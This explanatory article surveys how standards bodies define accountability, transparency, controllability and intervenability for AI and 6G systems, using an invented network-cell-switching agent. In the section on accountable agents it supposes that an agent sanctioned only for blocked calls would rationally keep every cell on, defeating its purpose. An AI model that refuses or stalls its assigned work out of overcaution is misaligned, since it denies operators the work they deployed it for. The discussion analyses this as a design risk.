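# Accountability, transparency, controllability and intervenability as trustworthiness characteristics of AI and communication systems

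## What trustworthiness standards are and who writes them

In trustworthiness standards, standards bodies define what makes a technical system deserve people's reliance and list the properties that count towards it. These standards apply to AI systems, communication networks and the organisations that build and run them. Four of the properties concern what people can find out about a system and what they can do about it. Accountability means either that someone can trace an action to whoever did it, or that somebody has a duty to answer for it. Transparency means that appropriate information reaches the people concerned. Controllability means that a human or another outside agent can intervene in the system's functioning. Intervenability means, in AI quality standards, that the operator can step in soon enough to prevent harm and, in privacy engineering, that affected people and authorities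 can intervene in the processing of data.

An invented example illustrates these terms. A mobile network company's network consists of radio cells, each the area that one antenna serves, and many cells carry almost no traffic after midnight. To cut its electricity bill, the company buys an AI agent that forecasts the traffic in every cell, switches off the ones the network can spare and switches them back on before morning. The software firm that developed the agent is its provider. The mobile company runs the agent, so it is the operator. The night-shift engineer who works with the agent is its user. People with phones use the network but not the agent, so in relation to the agent they are affected people. A switched-off cell could prevent them from calling an ambulance. A national communications regulator supervises the company.

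The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, calls the operator a "deployer". Lawyers may explain that word as "user", as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) does. The mobile company would then be the user, and there would be no term for the engineer.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude. The organisational researcher Roger Mayer and colleagues defined it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The person who trusts expects the other party to do something that matters, whether or not they can monitor or control that party. *Conceptualizing Trustworthiness and Trust in Communications* (Fettweis, Grünberg and colleagues, 2024) applies this definition almost unchanged to a human who trusts a technical system. For example, someone who sleeps with a phone on the nightstand is vulnerable to the actions of the mobile network and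 cannot check which network cells are on.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system and doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it. Trust, in Mayer's model, grows out of how people perceive the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Those perceptions can be wrong, so people may rely on a network that fails them or refuse a sound one because of a bad news story.

Engineers also have a practical reason to separate trustworthiness from trust. They can build and test a property of a system, while an attitude also depends on advertising, habit and hearsay. Fettweis and colleagues point out that hardly anyone can assess a digital system, and that even experts often lack the detailed information. They expect people to delegate the judgement to organisations that label products. Such a label is useful only if it attests to a property of the product rather than its popularity. The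 distinction between trustworthiness and trust does not depend on their wider model, for which the evidence is thin because they ran no experiments and Mayer's model was made for two individuals inside an organisation.

Telecommunications standards have not always distinguished a network's trustworthiness from people's trust in it. *An Overview of Trust Standards for Communication Networks and Future Digital World* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) describes a "trust index" for networks and services that adds up objective and subjective indicators. Such an index can rise because the network has improved or just because its customers are happier with it.

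### What the definition requires

*Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable ...". An advisory group arrived at nearly the same wording in 2019, after collecting contributions on how various committees used the term.

Stakeholders can have conflicting expectations. Phone users expect calls to go through at three in the morning, the mobile company expects a lower bill, and the regulator expects emergency coverage everywhere. An agent that cuts off coverage across a whole valley for four hours satisfies only the company. According to a note to the definition, the characteristics that need verification vary with the context, the sector and the product, but the definition has no rule for weighing one stakeholder against another. It also sets no minimum standard, so a poor system can qualify where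 people expect little.

Expectations also change while the system stays the same. Fettweis and colleagues give the example of DES, an encryption method from the 1970s. Breaking it took years then and takes minutes now for the same money. They suggest two values for a system, an absolute one that stays fixed and a relative one that follows current expectations. The ISO/IEC definition fits the relative one because it includes expectations.

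"Verifiable" adds a condition that the everyday word "trustworthy" lacks. ISO/IEC explain in another note that it includes measurability and demonstration by objective evidence. Suppose the agent has never blocked an emergency call, but the mobile company keeps no record of which cells were off and when. The agent may be excellent, but it is not trustworthy in this sense because nobody can show that it has never blocked an emergency call. A more recent standard, ISO 22373 (ISO, 2025), provides a data format for this purpose. The parties in a supply chain record their expectations in a "trustworthiness profile", next to claims that others can verify.

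The term "trustworthiness" clearly adds a demand for evidence, but a sceptic might otherwise see it as a new name for quality. Fettweis and colleagues concede that "quality" and "quality of service" have similarly broad definitions, but defend the separate word because it has a different emphasis. The ISO/IEC vocabulary leaves the question open, since it lists quality as one of the characteristics of trustworthiness.

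### Characteristic, measure and safeguard

A trustworthiness characteristic is a named property that contributes to a system's overall trustworthiness. Availability, for example, means that authorised people can reach and use the system when they want to. A measure is a variable whose value comes from measuring the characteristic, such as the share of minutes between midnight and 5 a.m. in which a phone in a given village can place a call. A safeguard is a technical or organisational means of achieving the characteristic, such as a rule that at least one cell covering each village stays on.

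Fettweis and colleagues make the same three-way division but call the safeguard a "control", as many standards do. This can be confusing alongside controllability, where "control" means acting on a system.

Companies can easily report a safeguard when they should report a measure. If the mobile company reports that its engineers have a button for switching every cell back on, it has reported a safeguard. Only a measure can show whether an engineer would notice the problem and press the button in time, and how many minutes later the last cell would be back on.

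According to Fettweis and colleagues, most characteristics have no generally accepted means of measurement, though confidentiality and availability are more tangible than privacy or benevolence. Trustworthiness as a whole is even harder to measure. A single number makes systems easy to compare but hides what went into it, while a separate value for each characteristic keeps the detail but makes comparison difficult. Computer security has a compromise in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives each software flaw one severity score that administrators can adjust to their own situation. Trustworthiness has no equivalent that works in all cases. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020) excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope.

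### The bodies and their documents

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, work through national members such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. They run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1. One of its working groups, WG 13, deals with trustworthiness in general and wrote the vocabulary. WG 13 has 124 registered members from 20 countries (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). It covers only concepts that apply across information technology and leaves particular fields to others. The subcommittee SC 42 covers AI and wrote the 2020 overview.

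These groups borrow definitions from each other, sometimes with small changes. ISO/IEC took the definition of controllability from the AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, and changed "an AI system" to "a system", so that it now covers a telephone exchange as well as a chatbot. The characteristics come from existing ISO and IEC vocabularies. Some have more than one definition because different fields used the same word differently, and this causes much of the later trouble with overlapping terms.

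Separate bodies cover communication networks. ITU-T, the standardisation arm of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, calls its standards "Recommendations". Its Study Group 13 produced a series on trust, which Wang and colleagues trace from a 2017 definition of a "trusted environment" to the trust index. The Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance (NGMN), an association of mobile operators, publishes reports and requirements, including one on trustworthiness in 6G, the coming generation of mobile networks. NGMN uses these to tell equipment makers what operators want, but they are not formal standards.

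In Europe, the general standards body CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC have a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, some of whose documents acquire a role in EU law. Standards groups hear about each other's definitions through liaison representatives, but they are not obliged to adopt them. WG 13, for example, exchanges representatives with SC 42, sends one to an ITU-T study group and receives two from the European Commission.

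National bodies vote to approve an International Standard. A technical specification requires less agreement and covers subjects that are still developing or on which full agreement is not yet possible. ISO/IEC TS 5723, which gives the most widely applicable definition of trustworthiness, is a technical specification (TS), not an International Standard. It contains definitions but no requirements, so a firm can use its terms but cannot certify a product against it. ISO/IEC closed a periodic review of the document in December 2025, and it remains current.

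A draft has less standing than either. ISO/IEC warned on working drafts and committee drafts of the vocabulary that the text could change without notice and that nobody may refer to it as an International Standard. WG 13's next major document, *Information technology — Trustworthiness — Overview and concepts* (the future ISO/IEC 31303), went through at least two committee drafts. By October 2026 it had reached the Draft International Standard ballot, in which national bodies vote. If it passes, it will be the group's first International Standard.

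### How a voluntary standard gains legal weight

ISO, IEC and CEN standards are voluntary in themselves. In the EU, a standard gains legal weight when it becomes a harmonised standard. The Commission requests the standard, the European standardisation bodies write and adopt it, and the Commission then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After publication, a provider whose AI system conforms to the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities initially assume the system meets the corresponding legal requirements. A provider may choose another route, but must then show compliance without that presumption.

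The European Commission's standardisation request limits a standard's presumption of conformity to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act that the standard covers. These articles include the rules on record-keeping, information for deployers and human oversight. A company that conformed to every ISO/IEC document on trustworthiness would gain no presumption unless the Commission had cited a European version.

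So far the Commission has cited one standard under the Act, EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems (internal procedures) of organisations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduces it as the first standard in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited in the Official Journal on 14 October. Providers that followed it in the three months between those dates did not yet have a presumption of conformity with the Act.

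The rest are late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the other standards were still in development. These standards shape what the law means in practice, so the way committees write them has also become an issue. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make that process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

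The delay helped to move the law itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment with the nickname Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. It has been in force since 27 July 2026 and postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems:

- From 2 December 2027 the duties apply to stand-alone systems in the areas that Annex III of the Act lists. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* names biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services among them. The earlier date was 2 August 2026.
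- From 2 August 2028 they apply to AI inside products that already fall under EU product safety law, such as medical devices and machinery.

It is not obvious that either date matters for the cell-switching agent. The agent is an AI system under the Act because it infers decisions from traffic data and those decisions change the physical world. A plain timer that cut the power at one o'clock would not qualify, since it infers nothing. Annex III includes critical infrastructure, which plausibly covers a mobile network, but that entry applies only if the AI is a "safety component". According to a recital of the amendment, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems that solely optimise performance or make a service more efficient do not count.

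An agent that the software firm sells only to save energy therefore probably falls outside the high-risk class, even though switching off a cell can block a call for an ambulance. If the firm also sold it to protect emergency coverage, its classification could change. As things stand, the mobile company would follow trustworthiness standards by choice, or because a contract or its regulator required it.

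## Which characteristics the catalogues list

Standards bodies, governments and researchers have each published their own catalogues of trustworthiness characteristics, so a company that follows such standards voluntarily has to choose among them. Nearly all the catalogues include security and reliability in some form. They differ on accountability, transparency, controllability and intervenability, mostly because they come from different fields.

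Five documents cover AI or information technology in general. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), numbered TS 5723, defines trustworthiness terms, and ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms. ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 25059, contains a quality model, which is a tree of properties that developers and buyers can use to specify and test an AI system. ISO members voted on a draft second edition between December 2025 and March 2026, and CEN's *Software engineering* (2025) is the European version of that draft. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) is a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

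The lists for communication systems all concern 6G. The engineer Gerhard Fettweis co-wrote a short article in 2022 that named nine properties, and he and colleagues built on it in 2024. NGMN's *6G Trustworthiness Considerations* (2023) gives the view of mobile operators. GCOT (2026) contains the 6G security and resilience principles of the Global Coalition on Telecommunications, whose government partners include Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

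| Catalogue | Accountability | Transparency | Controllability | Intervenability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Yes | Yes | Defined, but not among the examples | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) | Yes | Yes | As "user controllability" | Yes |
| CEN, draft of ISO/IEC 25059 (2025) | Yes | Yes | As "user controllability" | Yes |
| NIST (2023) | Yes, jointly with transparency | Yes, jointly with accountability | No, but human intervention comes under "safe" | No |
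| 6G article (2022) | Yes | No | No | No |
| NGMN (2023) | No, but in a detailed requirement | No | No | No |
| Fettweis and colleagues (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GCOT (2026) | No, but in the discussion of AI agents | No | No, but the text calls for human intervention | No |

Only Fettweis and colleagues list all four characteristics under these names. ISO/IEC 25059 comes close, but it lists user controllability, which is narrower than controllability because it covers only what the user can do. A "yes" in the table means only that the catalogue uses the name, and two catalogues may use the same name for different properties.

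### How the ISO/IEC lists grew

ISO/IEC 22989 seems to omit controllability from its examples of trustworthiness characteristics because the list was copied from an earlier document, not because the committee decided that controllability doesn't count. The 2020 overview of trustworthiness in AI by the subcommittee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 gave twelve examples: reliability, availability, resilience, security, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency, integrity, authenticity, quality and usability. ISO/IEC 22989 reuses this list and changes only a comma. SC 42's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a working table of the committee's terms, reproduces both versions. ISO/IEC 22989 also defines controllability, in the same group of terms as trustworthiness, but doesn't include it in the examples. Robustness and explainability are missing in the same way.

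TS 5723 lists fifteen characteristics, the same twelve plus accuracy, controllability and robustness. Its terms come from existing ISO and IEC vocabularies. Where those vocabularies defined a word in several ways, ISO/IEC chose the definitions that best fitted trustworthiness, keeping two each for integrity, quality, reliability, resilience and transparency. The list is therefore a selection from other committees' work rather than the result of an analysis of what makes a system worth relying on.

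This method favours words that already have a definition somewhere, which may be why intervenability is missing. ISO/IEC 25059, which defines it for AI systems, came out in June 2023, eleven months after TS 5723. The dates can't fully explain the omission, because the drafters were willing to borrow from unpublished work. An April 2022 draft of TS 5723 took controllability from ISO/IEC 22989, with a dash in place of the publication year. The drafters may not have known about the definition in ISO/IEC 25059, or they may have thought that controllability covered the idea.

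### Software quality and ethics in the AI lists

ISO/IEC 25059 belongs to SQuaRE, a family of software quality standards, and extends the family's general model for software products, ISO/IEC 25010. The committee extended it because AI systems can replace human decision-making, work from noisy or incomplete data, give probabilistic results and adapt during operation. CEN adopted the 2023 edition unchanged as a European Standard (CEN, *Software engineering*, 2024), but this did not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

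The draft second edition has nine main characteristics for the product, each with several sub-characteristics. Six sub-characteristics are additions for AI: functional adaptability, environmental sustainability, robustness, transparency, user controllability and intervenability. Accountability comes unchanged from the general software model, where it is a sub-characteristic of security, alongside confidentiality, integrity, authenticity and non-repudiation (proof that someone did something, so they cannot later deny it).

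CEN's draft places the four as follows:

| Main characteristic | Sub-characteristics in the draft |
|---|---|
| Security | Confidentiality, integrity, non-repudiation, **accountability**, authenticity, resistance, **intervenability** |
| Interaction capability (formerly usability) | Appropriateness recognisability, learnability, operability, user error protection, user engagement, inclusivity, user assistance, self-descriptiveness, **user controllability**, **transparency** |

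This layout puts intervention by the user under interaction capability and intervention by the operator under security. With the cell-switching agent, the user is the night-shift engineer, who can overrule a switch-off, and the operator is the mobile company, which can stop the agent before someone is unable to reach an ambulance. Both may depend on the same button. If the company gives the interaction items to its interface designers and the security items to its security team, the two groups will either assess that button by different criteria or each assume that the other has assessed it.

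Security is also an odd category for intervenability. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary by a software architecture project, describes the security characteristic as protecting information and data so that people and systems have the right degree of access. An operator who intervenes to prevent harm may not be protecting any data. Intervenability seems to fit better under the draft's separate safety characteristic, which has sub-characteristics such as "fail safe" and "hazard warning".

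The product model covers only the system itself. A second model, for quality in use, covers what happens when people use the system in a real setting. It includes "societal and ethical risk mitigation", the degree to which a product reduces risks to society. A note to the definition lists accountability, fairness, transparency and explainability, human control of technology, privacy, respect for the rule of law, labour practices and several more, which clearly shows the influence of AI ethics. Accountability and transparency appear in both models, and "human control of technology" adds something like controllability under yet another heading. A tester could time how long a cell takes to come back on, but could hardly give "respect for the rule of law" a value in the same way.

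The draft also introduces a third model for AI services, which includes "traceability", the degree to which someone can trace a service's outcomes to or from the users' needs. It does not cover accountability in the tracing sense, such as the log of which agent switched off which cell.

The text may still change. arc42 already refers to a final draft, while CEN gives July 2027 as the publication date. The version that went to the vote needed another edit because its definition of "control" has a note about social sustainability, apparently left over from the previous entry.

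NIST combines engineering and ethics more openly. Its seven characteristics are validity with reliability; safety; security with resilience; accountability with transparency; explainability with interpretability; privacy; and fairness, including the management of harmful bias. In NIST's diagram, "valid and reliable" is the base for the others, while "accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside them because it relates to them all. NIST pairs accountability with transparency on the ground that the first presupposes the second, since people cannot hold anyone to account for a decision they know nothing about.

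NIST took definitions of reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety from TS 5723, but not its definition of controllability. Under "safe", they recommend being able to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended behaviour, or to have a human intervene. Under "valid and reliable", they note that people may need to intervene where an AI system cannot detect or correct its own errors. Intervention is therefore a safeguard for other characteristics rather than a characteristic in its own right. NIST are revising the framework, so this could change.

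### Security goals in the communications lists

Computer security specialists have long described what they protect as a set of goals, such as confidentiality, integrity and availability. Fettweis and colleagues also count accountability among these goals, which explains why it is the only one of the four characteristics in the 2022 article. That article listed nine properties: privacy, security, integrity, resilience, reliability, availability, accountability, authenticity and device independence.

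Security engineers usually begin with an attacker who wants to read, alter or block data. Accountability helps them identify the attacker. Controllability and intervenability matter most when a system does damage without an attacker, such as when an AI agent misjudges the traffic and turns off the only radio cell covering a village. A list of characteristics that starts from attacks can easily miss this case.

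*Definition and Impact of Trustworthiness* (Achouche, Roitzsch and colleagues, 2023) describes the approach of COREnext, an EU-funded project on 6G hardware, and its focus shifts towards security as it proceeds. It begins with the same nine properties. The next chapter describes trustworthiness as a group of five requirements (reliability, availability, security, privacy and integrity), omitting accountability without arguing against it. The paper then lists the minimum security aspects that the COREnext platform must include (authentication, confidentiality, isolation of components, data integrity and service availability), followed by a catalogue of attacks.

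NGMN lists five aspects of trustworthiness, security, privacy, reliability, resilience and safety, which it adapted from NIST's framework for cyber-physical systems (computers joined to physical machinery). NIST has a different list for AI, and only that list has accountability and transparency as headings. The contents of a list seem to depend more on the field it covers than on the organisation that wrote it.

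The security origin of NGMN's list shows in its details, though it doesn't explain the whole list, since safety and reliability are not purely security goals. NGMN's only safety requirement is to protect data about human actions so that nobody gets hurt. Accountability appears one level below the listed characteristics, in a security requirement that the links, devices and data processing in an industrial process be "accountable and auditable in real-time". NGMN puts a related requirement, about auditing network operations for critical services, under reliability. Under privacy, NGMN wants users to control their sensitive data, which is close to intervenability in the privacy sense, though it does not use the word.

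To widen the range, Fettweis and colleagues start with eight properties from the 2022 article, replacing security with confidentiality and leaving out device independence. From TS 5723 they add accuracy, robustness, transparency, controllability, safety and usability. Finally, they add benevolence, functional and non-functional capabilities, and intervenability, for a total of seventeen. Benevolence comes from the social science model of trust, where it describes how far the trusted party considers the trusting party's well-being. They don't define intervenability or say where it comes from.

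Later 6G documents have not necessarily followed them. GCOT want 6G systems to achieve containment (limiting how far an attacker or malicious software can spread), confidentiality, integrity, resilience and regulatory compliance. None of the four characteristics is on that list yet, but the explanatory text covers the concerns behind controllability and accountability, because GCOT expect AI agents to become a significant feature of these networks. They ask network companies to make sure that people can still intervene in network management, given the risk of "failures or over-corrections driven by AI systems". They also want a discussion of which actions an agent may take alone, and they warn that it is hard to determine who is accountable for tasks that agents handle. All of this would apply to the cell-switching agent.

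### One word, several definitions

Documents from the same committee can use the same word with different meanings. The matrix from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is meant to address this. It has 42 rows of terms and 20 columns of documents, some published and some in draft, and its cells show whether a document defines a term, imports a definition or gives guidance on it.

The 2020 overview defines accountability as the ability to trace an entity's actions to that entity alone, while ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as the state of being accountable, which involves an allocated responsibility. A perfect log of the agent's switching would satisfy the 2020 definition even if nobody had to answer for a blocked call. The matrix marks that definition as a deprecated early working version, so the committee had seen the problem, but a note in ISO/IEC TS 5723 still includes the tracing sense.

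Definitions of transparency differ in what people should get to see. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it separately for organisations and for systems, and for systems it requires that appropriate information reach the relevant stakeholders. A report on testing AI, also in the matrix, defines transparency as the level of access to the algorithm and the data. If the software firm gave the regulator a full account of the agent's performance and limitations but kept the algorithm secret, the agent would do well under the ISO/IEC definition for systems but badly under the testing report's definition.

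Whether an agent counts as autonomous can depend on the definition. The testing report defines "autonomy" as the ability to work for sustained periods without human intervention, so an agent that runs all night qualifies. ISO/IEC 22989 requires the system to be able to change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention. The agent does not qualify under this definition because it can only save electricity in the network where the company installed it. The 2020 overview alone gives two definitions of "value", one as a unit of data and the other as a belief that an organisation holds.

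Controllability is the exception among the four. TS 8200, a later SC 42 project on controllability, copied its definition of the term from ISO/IEC 22989 word for word. Intervenability has no row in the matrix, although the draft of the first edition of ISO/IEC 25059 has a column. This is curious because the matrix was a tool for planners in SC 42's working group 3, and DIN's *Software engineering* (2026) names the same group as responsible for ISO/IEC 25059.

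### Whether a list can be complete

Fettweis and colleagues call a comprehensive list of characteristics the first challenge in reasoning about trustworthiness. They say that their own lists are "by no means exhaustive" and expect that AI and blockchains may require additions. They also say that they chose the items with a focus on security and privacy. Their seventeen items omit two of ISO/IEC's fifteen, quality and security, but include several parts of security.

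ISO/IEC and NIST do not claim that their lists are complete. ISO/IEC introduce the fifteen characteristics in TS 5723 with "for instance" and state that the relevant ones vary with the context. NIST writes that "rarely do all characteristics apply in every setting". Neither remark rules out a complete master list from which each project could take what it needs.

The definition of trustworthiness is a bigger obstacle to a complete list. If a trustworthy system is one that verifiably meets its stakeholders' expectations, the list would have to cover everything that any stakeholder might come to expect. ISO/IEC 25059 shows how quickly a list can become outdated. The committee offers its model for comparing requirements "for completeness", yet the draft second edition, two years after the first, adds environmental sustainability and a whole model for services. Requirements that passed the comparison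 in 2023 could therefore fail it under the new edition.

A list can escape this problem if its items are broad enough. "Quality" in TS 5723 can cover almost any expectation, and so can "functional/non-functional capabilities" in the list by Fettweis and colleagues. But an engineer can't tell from such a broad item what to check. The number of items depends on how finely someone divides them, so it isn't a good guide either. NGMN count five aspects in their report, but Fettweis and colleagues count seven when describing it, because they replace security with its three parts.

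So a universal list that is also specific enough to use seems out of reach. A more modest goal is a complete list for one system and a known group of stakeholders, and the catalogues can help check it for omissions. The mobile company could first ask callers, the regulator and its own engineers what they expect of the agent, then compare their answers with more than one catalogue. NGMN's five aspects would remind it to protect the agent from hackers, but it would need a list such as ISO/IEC 25059 to be reminded that an engineer must be able to switch the cells back on in time.

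## Accountability: tracing an action and answering for it

The trustworthiness vocabulary, ISO/IEC TS 5723, gives two meanings of accountability in notes to a single entry. For systems, accountability means being able to trace an entity's actions uniquely to that entity. In governance, it is the obligation of a person or organisation to account for its activities, accept responsibility for them and disclose the results.

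The tracing sense comes from ISO 7498-2, a 1989 standard on security in computer networks, where an "entity" can be a program or a machine as well as a person. The answering sense comes from ISO/IEC 38500, a standard for the directors who oversee an organisation's information technology, and ISO/TS 21089, a specification on the flow of health information. A marked-up draft from April 2022 adds "For systems" before one borrowed definition and "In a governance context" before the other.

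Under this division, machines trace actions and people answer for them. This works well enough for a telephone exchange, but less well for the cell-switching agent, which makes decisions an engineer would otherwise make.

### Who answers to whom

The TS 5723 entry does not specify to whom anyone must answer. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, includes this in its definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, regulator or professional body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

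*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes how Schillemans later split this process into phases. After a blocked emergency call, the mobile company would first send the regulator a report (the information phase). The regulator would then ask why the agent was able to switch off the last cell in a valley, and the company would defend its settings (the debating phase). Finally, the regulator would reach a conclusion and decide whether to impose a sanction (the judgment phase).

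A sanction is only one possible outcome. Cranefield and Oren also list the remedies that Gibbons identified in work on public services: correcting the failure, compensating people for harm and guaranteeing that the failure will not happen again. A rule that keeps one cell on all night would probably help the residents of the valley more than a fine.

ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary, comes closer to Bovens than TS 5723 does. Its entry, which ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reproduces in its matrix, has a note that one party answers *to* another for something, by particular means and criteria. This covers the actor, the forum and the conduct. The "means" could be a report or a hearing, and the "criteria" could be a target for emergency coverage. But the note does not cover questions, judgement or consequences, so a company could satisfy it by sending the regulator an annual form, even if the regulator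 never read it. Under TS 5723, which lacks this note, a page on the company's website might be enough.

The term "accountability" is used even more loosely outside the standards. Cranefield and Oren cite a reviewer who found 113 conceptions of it in 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations. A contract that requires an "accountable" agent without defining the word therefore leaves most of the requirement unspecified.

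### One sense without the other

Suppose that at 02:14 the agent switches off the only cell covering a valley, and at 02:40 a resident tries to call an ambulance and gets no signal.

In one version of the story, every switching command in the log has a digital signature that only the agent's secret key can produce, so the regulator can establish within minutes that the agent sent the command. The mobile company blames the software firm's forecast, the software firm blames the traffic threshold that the company chose, and both mention that an engineer was on duty. Nobody had ever decided who was responsible, and a key can't attend a hearing or pay compensation. The command can therefore be fully traced to the agent, but nobody is answerable for it.

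In the other version, the company's head of network operations takes responsibility on the first day, apologises and compensates the family. But the system overwrites its logs after a week, and the regulator first asks questions in the third week. By then nobody can find out whether the agent, the engineer or an intruder switched off the cell, so the company can't credibly guarantee that the failure won't recur.

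The regulator would then have to judge the company's account by how convincing it sounds. Cranefield and Oren describe a similar contrast in the history of accountability. Officials in ancient Athens had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year, and were judged on how persuasive they were. Managerial accountability grew out of the audit of estates, where a steward had to produce accurate books that an auditor could check against clear standards. The forum needs a log, like the steward's books, to check the company's account, but the log can't justify the decision to let an agent switch off the last cell in a valley.

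### Agents that delegate to other agents

Tracing becomes harder when an agent passes work on. The cell-switching agent might get its traffic forecasts from another firm's agent and leave the switching to a third agent, supplied by the antenna maker. If all three use the same key, nobody can trace a command *uniquely* to one of them, and the system fails the definition from 1989. With separate keys, the log would show that the antenna maker's agent sent the command, but not who had asked for it or which forecast it was based on. To make that traceable, each agent would also have to record who delegated each task, with what limits, and what came back.

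Cranefield and Oren want agents to take part in accountability by demanding accounts from each other and giving them. For example, the switching agent could ask the forecasting agent why it had predicted an empty valley, learn that a sensor had failed, and require it to warn about missing data in future. Before any such exchange, the agent that may have to give an account must decide what information to keep, and the agent that may demand one must decide when to ask.

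Their paper is a viewpoint with a research agenda, and some of its claims depend on how developers build the agents. They argue that a rational agent will devote more resources to goals for which it is accountable, to avoid sanctions. This works only if a sanction, such as losing the permission to switch cells, affects what the agent does.

Cranefield and Oren also discuss a known drawback of accountability, that people who expect to answer for their decisions become more cautious. They attribute this to human psychology and don't expect it in rational agents. This seems too optimistic. An agent that is sanctioned for every blocked call but not for wasted electricity has a rational reason to leave every cell on all night, and the company would then gain nothing from having bought it.

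A person or an organisation must ultimately answer for what the agents do, however well the agents explain their actions to each other, since software can't compensate a family. The notes in TS 5723 allow for this by tying accountability to an allocated responsibility, which can come from regulation, an agreement or delegation. The mobile company could make the forecasting firm answerable to it by contract, but the company would still be answerable to the regulator.

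### How engineers make actions traceable

Tracing an action first requires knowing who took it. According to Tampere University's course material on computer security, accountability for legal or disciplinary purposes is only as strong as the authentication of users (the check that they are who they claim to be). If four engineers share a password, even a flawless log won't show which of them acted.

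The second is a log that reveals tampering. A common method is the hash chain. For each new entry, a program calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is the function that calculates the new fingerprint. If someone alters entry 500, it no longer matches its fingerprint. Correcting that fingerprint creates a mismatch at entry 501, and so on to the end of the log.

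Tampere University points out that a hash chain can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent one. But someone who controls the entire log can recalculate every later fingerprint after a deletion, or cut off the newest entries, and the remaining log will look intact. The mobile company could guard against this by sending the latest fingerprint to the regulator every hour.

A hash chain also doesn't help with records that never reach the log. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 9.66% of records disappeared without warning when two writers added to the same log at once, and 31.32% when eight did. The software that read the log also skipped damaged lines silently unless someone counted them separately. These figures come from a single system, and a better-designed log might lose nothing, but they are a reason to test a log under the load it will have when the agent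 switches off hundreds of cells within minutes at one in the morning.

The company must also decide how long to keep the records and what happens when the storage is full. The system can overwrite old entries, which destroys evidence, or it can stop until it can log again. The cell-switching agent should switch all the sleeping cells back on before it stops, because otherwise they would stay off.

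### The audit-trail ratio

*The Applicability of ISO/IEC 25023 Measures to the Integration of Agents* (2021) lists user audit trail completeness and system log retention as the two accountability measures in ISO/IEC 25023, the SQuaRE standard for measuring software quality. A draft revision of the standard (ISO/IEC, 2026) still has a heading for accountability measures.

Audit trail completeness is a ratio:

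completeness = accesses recorded in the logs ÷ accesses made

If engineers and programs access the switching function 800 times in one night and the logs contain 784 of those accesses, the value is 784 ÷ 800 = 0.98. If the logs lost records at the rates in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, the value would be about 0.90 with two writers and 0.69 with eight.

The ratio counts every access equally, although most are routine and a few may matter a great deal. Even with a score of 0.98, the sixteen missing accesses could include the command that switched off the valley's cell. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the entries are genuine or identify the right person, so it could be 1 even when the four engineers share one password.

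The contents of each entry also matter. *On the Factors in Quantum Software Quality* (2026) has a stricter ratio for quantum software, which divides the number of security-relevant actions with complete audit records by the total number of security-relevant actions. A complete record might need the actor, time, resource, action and outcome. If only 600 of the 800 accesses have all five fields, the result falls from 0.98 to 0.75.

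Both ratios need an independent count for the denominator, because a tester who takes the number of accesses from the log will always get 1. The 2021 paper on agents and automation systems suggests building the accountability measures into the interfaces between software agents and low-level controls. For the mobile company, that would be the point where a radio cell receives its commands. The cells could count the commands they receive, and the company could compare the total with the agent's log.

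Neither of the two accountability measures in ISO/IEC 25023 covers whether anyone answers for an action. The company could devise its own, such as the share of serious incidents for which a named manager gave the regulator an account within ten days, or the share of promised remedies that it carried out. These measures would at least show when an operator keeps excellent logs but does not answer for its actions.

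### Logging under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their operation, according to the summary in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025). The logs must help people detect risks and substantial modifications, let the provider follow the system after its release, and let the deployer monitor it in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Logs for these systems must identify the people who verified the results.

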